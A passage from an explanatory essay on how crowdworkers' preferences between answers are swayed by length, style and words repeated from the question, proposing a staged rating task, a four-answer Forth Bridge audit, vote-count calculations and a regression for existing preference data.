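Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive texts, although the researchers found the most there. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 texts in each style, so the exact gaps are uncertain. They were also testing their own hypothesis, which could have biased them. But the crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they needed only the request on their screens to spot an inconsistency. Style evidently swayed them even though they were asked about errors directly, and repeated words could sway raters in the same way.

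Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately instead of picking one overall winner. GPT-4's judgements of accuracy improved significantly, but crowdworkers' didn't. The crowdworkers had no source passage, so asking them about accuracy separately gave them nothing new to check the answers against.

### Why keep the comparison?

If preferences are so easy to sway, researchers could instead have raters score each answer on a list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece of work at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). For some tasks the lawyers scored each text against a rubric written by legal experts, and for others they compared two texts at a time.

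Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. They were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73. The gap in accuracy was smaller for single judgements, with comparisons favouring the better text 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%. Pooling many votes produces a nearly perfect order from a modest advantage in each vote, but it also strengthens any bias the raters share.

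Length was mixed up with quality in these texts. In 99.3% of comparisons, the text with the higher intended quality was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent text and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent text by about as much as the old version had been shorter. The excellent text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate the part that length played (L) and the part left for everything else (Q), they assumed:

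```
win rate when the excellent text is longer  = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
win rate when the excellent text is shorter = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

L = 13.3 points, Q = 7.0 points
```

So about 66% of the excellent texts' original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 44% to 94%. The calculation also assumes that extra length helps the excellent text exactly as much as reduced length hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker text changed only its length. Some of the length effect may be reasonable, since a longer legal analysis may cover more.

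It makes sense to ask raters directly whether the passage supports an answer, and to use comparisons for qualities that are harder to list, such as clarity. The rubrics' poor results are only weak evidence against this, because the legal rubrics had as many as 26 criteria per task and were meant to capture depth, precision and judgement. Whether a passage gives 1890 or 1882 is a much narrower question.

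### A task in five steps

A preference task could combine the two like this:

1. Show the dialogue, the question and the passage, and explain that the passage may support both answers, one or neither.
2. Have raters mark the sentence in the passage that supports each answer, or choose "none".
3. Ask whether the passage supports the whole of each answer, and whether the answer responds to the question.
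4. Only then ask which answer is better, with "both are good" and "neither is good enough" as options.
5. Mix in items whose right answers the researcher already knows.

No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence. The closest precedent is *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), which describes GopherCite, a model that quotes evidence for its answers. Raters saw two answers, each with its quote. They marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it, then chose the better one or a tie. The study didn't compare this with a plain preference question, so it shows that raters can work in this order but not that doing so makes them less biased.

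The passage in step 1 takes time to read, and it has to contain the answer. Chiesurin and colleagues also asked whether the gold passage was relevant to the question when they collected their expert judgements. It is better to check this in advance, because if the date is missing from the passage, raters can't fairly choose between 1882 and 1890.

Step 2 is meant to stop raters from skipping the passage and to record where they looked. *ER-Test* (2022) paid crowdworkers $0.25 to label an item and $0.35 to label it and mark their evidence, based on the researchers' rough estimates of the time each would take. A 40% increase is a fair first guess for the added cost here. Agreement was about the same with marking (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70) as without it (0.74), so marking didn't seem to make people more consistent. The effect of marking on accuracy in preference tasks is untested.

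Highlighting the right sentence for raters would save time but might not improve their judgments. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) found that good highlights usually made workers faster without making their decisions better than those of workers who saw no highlights. The researcher also couldn't tell from a ready-made highlight who had read the passage.

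Asking raters to mark the text that supports an answer has two weaknesses. For the wrong answer "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882", the correct response is "none", which is also the quickest, so a rater could give it without checking. A rater who matches words could also mark "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890" as support, because everything except the date matches.

Step 3 asks about the whole answer and is meant to catch that second mistake. Small errors are common enough to justify this question. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts marked exactly where the errors were, and 42.4% of the factual ones took up only a phrase. Raters could also cross out any words in the answer that the passage doesn't support, which would draw their attention to "1882". That would take even longer, and it hasn't been tested in this setting.

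The wording of step 3 matters too. Menick and colleagues told raters that the evidence must be enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, which is a good standard. They also told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. For judging faithfulness, it would be better to leave out this second instruction, because a passage can support a false answer. The separate question about whether the answer responds to the user catches replies that are fully supported but irrelevant.

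The preference question comes after these checks so that raters have the results in mind when they choose. Hosking and colleagues offer some evidence that order matters. Some of their crowdworkers marked errors before giving an overall score, and those scores correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error than the scores of people who hadn't looked for errors. The researchers attribute this to priming, but it could also arise because the same person gave both judgements. Someone who disliked a text might have marked more errors in it and scored it lower, whatever the order.

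If priming does occur, the preferences raters give after checking for support may not predict what users will choose when nobody asks them to check. A researcher who wants to know that should ask a separate group only which answer they prefer. Hosking and colleagues separated their groups in this way, blocking anyone who had marked errors from also giving overall scores.

### Items with known answers

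Test items with known answers need errors as subtle as those raters normally miss. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal text with one written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time. Yet in the second experiment, crowdworkers marked factual errors far less often than the researchers did.

Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of a set of test items. This screening produces consistent raters, but it could select people who share the researchers' tastes. A better test for faithfulness is whether raters respond correctly in step 3 to answers in which the researcher has planted an error. The test set should include both faithful and unfaithful answers, with some of each repeating the question, so that nobody can pass by always choosing "none" or always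 distrusting the answer that repeats the question.

Ten yes-or-no test items would catch most people who guess, since a guesser gets eight or more right only about 5% of the time. If one item in ten is a test, the researcher needs about 11% more judgements to end up with the same number of ordinary ones.

The whole task would cost more than a simple vote. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair for overall scores and £0.60 for error marking, which covered more questions than this task would. In return, the researcher learns why a rater chose the answer with the wrong date:

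| Rater's verdict on the 1882 answer | Prefers the 1890 answer | Prefers the 1882 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Noticed the error and rejected the answer | Noticed the error but liked the answer better |
| Supported | Missed the error, but chose correctly for another reason | Missed the error |

The two cases in the right-hand column need different remedies. If raters miss the error, they need a clearer passage or more time. If they notice it and don't mind, the researcher has to decide whether to count their preference. Developers can also use the support judgements in training. Menick and colleagues first trained GopherCite only on answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported, regardless of which answer they preferred.

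### An audit with four answers

A researcher who builds such a task still needs to find out whether repeated words influence the votes. One way is to write four answers to "When was the Forth Bridge opened?", so that lexical alignment and faithfulness vary independently:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890." | "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1882." |
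| Doesn't repeat it | "That crossing began service on 4 March 1890." | "That crossing began service on 4 March 1882." |

All four answers are full sentences of eight or nine words. Those in the top row repeat five of the question's six words, and those in the bottom row repeat none. The wrong date includes the day and month so that the two columns differ only in the year.

Wu and Aji used a similar design to study length. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 questions with different numbers of factual errors, in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. They then turned people's choices into Elo ratings. These are the crowdworkers' ratings for the two extremes of accuracy:

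| | About 100 words | About 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| No factual errors | 1091 | 970 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 937 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors to a long answer lowered its rating by only 66. On these ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short correct answer much higher (1029 to 892). A single comparison between a long wrong answer and a short right one couldn't have separated the effect of length from the effect of errors.

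The four Forth Bridge answers make six possible pairs. In the table, "Bridge" stands for an answer that repeats the question and "Crossing" for one that doesn't.

| Pair | What the votes measure |
|---|---|
| Bridge 1882 or Crossing 1890 | How often the wrong answer wins when only it repeats the question |
| Crossing 1882 or Bridge 1890 | How often the wrong answer wins when only the right one repeats the question |
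| Bridge 1882 or Bridge 1890 | How often the wrong answer wins when both repeat the question |
| Crossing 1882 or Crossing 1890 | How often the wrong answer wins when neither does |
| Bridge 1890 or Crossing 1890 | Whether raters prefer repetition in correct answers |
| Bridge 1882 or Crossing 1882 | Whether raters reject two wrong answers, and which one they choose if they don't |

The main result is the difference between the first two rows. Suppose the wrong answer wins 30% of the time when it repeats the question and 20% when the right answer does. Raters see the same passage and the same two dates in both cases, so the ten-point difference must come from the change in wording. It combines the help that repetition gives the wrong answer in the first row with the help it gives the right answer in the second. If the two effects are equal, as in the model that Yang and colleagues used for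 length, each accounts for five points.

The fifth row resembles the 2023 trust experiment. If raters prefer repetition in that row but not in the first two, they like repeated words, but not enough to prefer an answer with a wrong date.

The researcher should count a win only when a rater chooses the wrong answer alone. A rater who votes for "both" also accepts the wrong date, so those votes should be reported separately. Each rater should see only one pair per question, and half the raters should see the answers in reverse order. The wrong answers must also contain errors that raters sometimes miss. If every rater immediately notices that 1882 is wrong, the wrong answer will almost never win in either condition, and the researcher will learn little about harder errors.

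### The trouble with "that crossing"

It is hard to remove the question's words without making an answer vaguer. "That crossing" works much like a pronoun, because the reader has to look back at the question to see which crossing it means. Raters in the trust experiment favoured answers without pronouns. If raters dislike "that crossing" for the same reason, the wrong answer will win more often in the first row of the table and less often in the second, and the audit will overestimate the effect of repetition.

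A more specific name can still confuse raters. Some would mistake "the Queensferry railway crossing" for the Queensferry Crossing, a nearby road bridge. It would be easier to choose questions about things with two familiar names. If the question mentions "the UK", for instance, one answer can say "the UK" and the other "Britain". A separate group could then read each answer with its question and say what the name refers to, and the researcher could drop the items that confuse them.

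The audit could also include a third wording, "It was opened on 4 March 1890", and its counterpart with 1882. These answers use a pronoun but still repeat two of the question's words. If they do about as badly as the "crossing" answers, vagueness is a more likely explanation than the missing words.

The passage's wording could also favour the "Bridge" answers, so half the raters should see a version of the passage closer to the other wording, such as "The railway crossing over the Forth began service on 4 March 1890".

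### How many votes does it need?

To plan the audit, a researcher has to decide how small an effect it should be able to detect. For a rise from 20% to 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the calculation is:

```
votes per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
                    = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01
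                    ≈ 290
```

This calculation assumes independent votes, so the total must be multiplied by 1 + (votes per item − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between votes on the same item. The trust experiment needs the same correction. With five votes per item and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, and each condition needs about 640 votes on 128 items.

| Votes per item | Items per condition | Votes per condition |
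|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 128 | 640 |
| 20 | 98 | 1,960 |

Five votes per item is a reasonable compromise. Collecting 20, as in the trust experiment, triples the total number of votes and saves only 30 items. A single vote per item uses raters' time most efficiently, but the researcher has to write many more answers and can't measure agreement. The correlation of 0.3 is only a planning assumption, and a small pilot would give a better figure.

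The same 128 questions can be used in both conditions if different people judge each version. At two minutes per judgement and $16 an hour, the 1,280 judgements for the two main conditions would cost about $680 before platform fees. All six pairs would cost about $2,050 and take 3,840 judgements, close to the 3,750 that Chiesurin and colleagues collected for their preference task.

Smaller effects take many more votes to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 independent votes per condition, or 2,400 with the same allowance for similar votes. An audit with 640 votes per condition could easily miss a rise that small, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that the task is free of the effect.

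The audit can also test whether the five-step task works. The researcher would randomly assign raters to either the five steps or a plain preference question, and run the two main conditions with both. If repetition raises the wrong answer's win rate from 20% to 30% with the plain question but leaves it at 20% with the five steps, the steps have removed the bias. Detecting this takes more votes, because the researcher is comparing one difference with another. The test would need about 540 independent votes for each of the four combinations of task and condition, or roughly 1,200 with five votes per item.

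### Using votes that already exist

Many researchers have old preference data and no budget for an audit. They can estimate the effect of repeated words with a regression like the mixed-effects model described earlier, provided they have the individual votes and know which answers were faithful. This version adds a term (b₄) that allows repetition to help unfaithful answers more than faithful ones:

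```
score = b₁ × overlap + b₂ × length + b₃ × faithfulness
        + b₄ × overlap × faithfulness

log odds of choosing A over B = score of A − score of B
```

Overlap could be measured as alignment recall, and faithfulness coded as 1 for faithful answers and 0 for unfaithful ones. If repetition helps unfaithful answers more than faithful ones, b₄, the coefficient on the interaction between overlap and faithfulness, will be negative. The full model would keep the pair and rater effects.

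If answer A is "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" and answer B is "4 March 1890", A has 0.83 more overlap and four more words, but only B is faithful. With invented regression coefficients of b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.05, b₃ = 1.5 and b₄ = 0, the log odds of choosing A are 0.83 + 0.20 − 1.50 = −0.47, a 38% chance. Without the difference in overlap, the log odds would be −1.30, a 21% chance. Repetition could therefore nearly double the wrong answer's chances even when faithfulness is the strongest influence.

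Three precautions from Hou and colleagues' citation study would be useful here. They put all the differences on a common scale to compare the effects of features with different units, checked that the features weren't too closely correlated to separate, and controlled for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. The last control would matter for the 2023 data, because GPT-3's answers contained much more information as well as more repeated words.

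The regression still can't establish that repeated words cause people to choose an answer. Answers that repeat the question may also be more polite, more confident or better organised, and b₁ will include the effects of any such traits the researcher hasn't measured. If one system nearly always repeats the question and the other rarely does, there may be too few exceptions to distinguish a preference for repetition from a preference for that system.

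Controlling for length is awkward too. Adding "The Forth Bridge was opened on" to "4 March 1890" makes it longer, so some of the extra length is part of the repetition. With length in the model, b₁ measures raters' preference for the repetitive answer over an equally long one that uses other words. Without it, b₁ also includes any preference for longer answers. These are different effects, so it would be sensible to report both estimates.

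The result also depends on the faithfulness labels. If the experts who supplied them were also swayed by repetition, they would have marked some repetitive wrong answers as faithful. The regression would then attribute votes to faithfulness that were due to repetition. A researcher who uses this model also has to leave out ties, as Hou and colleagues did, including every case where raters rejected both answers.

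One way to check the estimate is to reword the answers to a few dozen of the old questions, as in the audit, and collect new votes on them. If b₁ predicts the change in those votes reasonably well, it is more likely to be reliable for the rest of the data.
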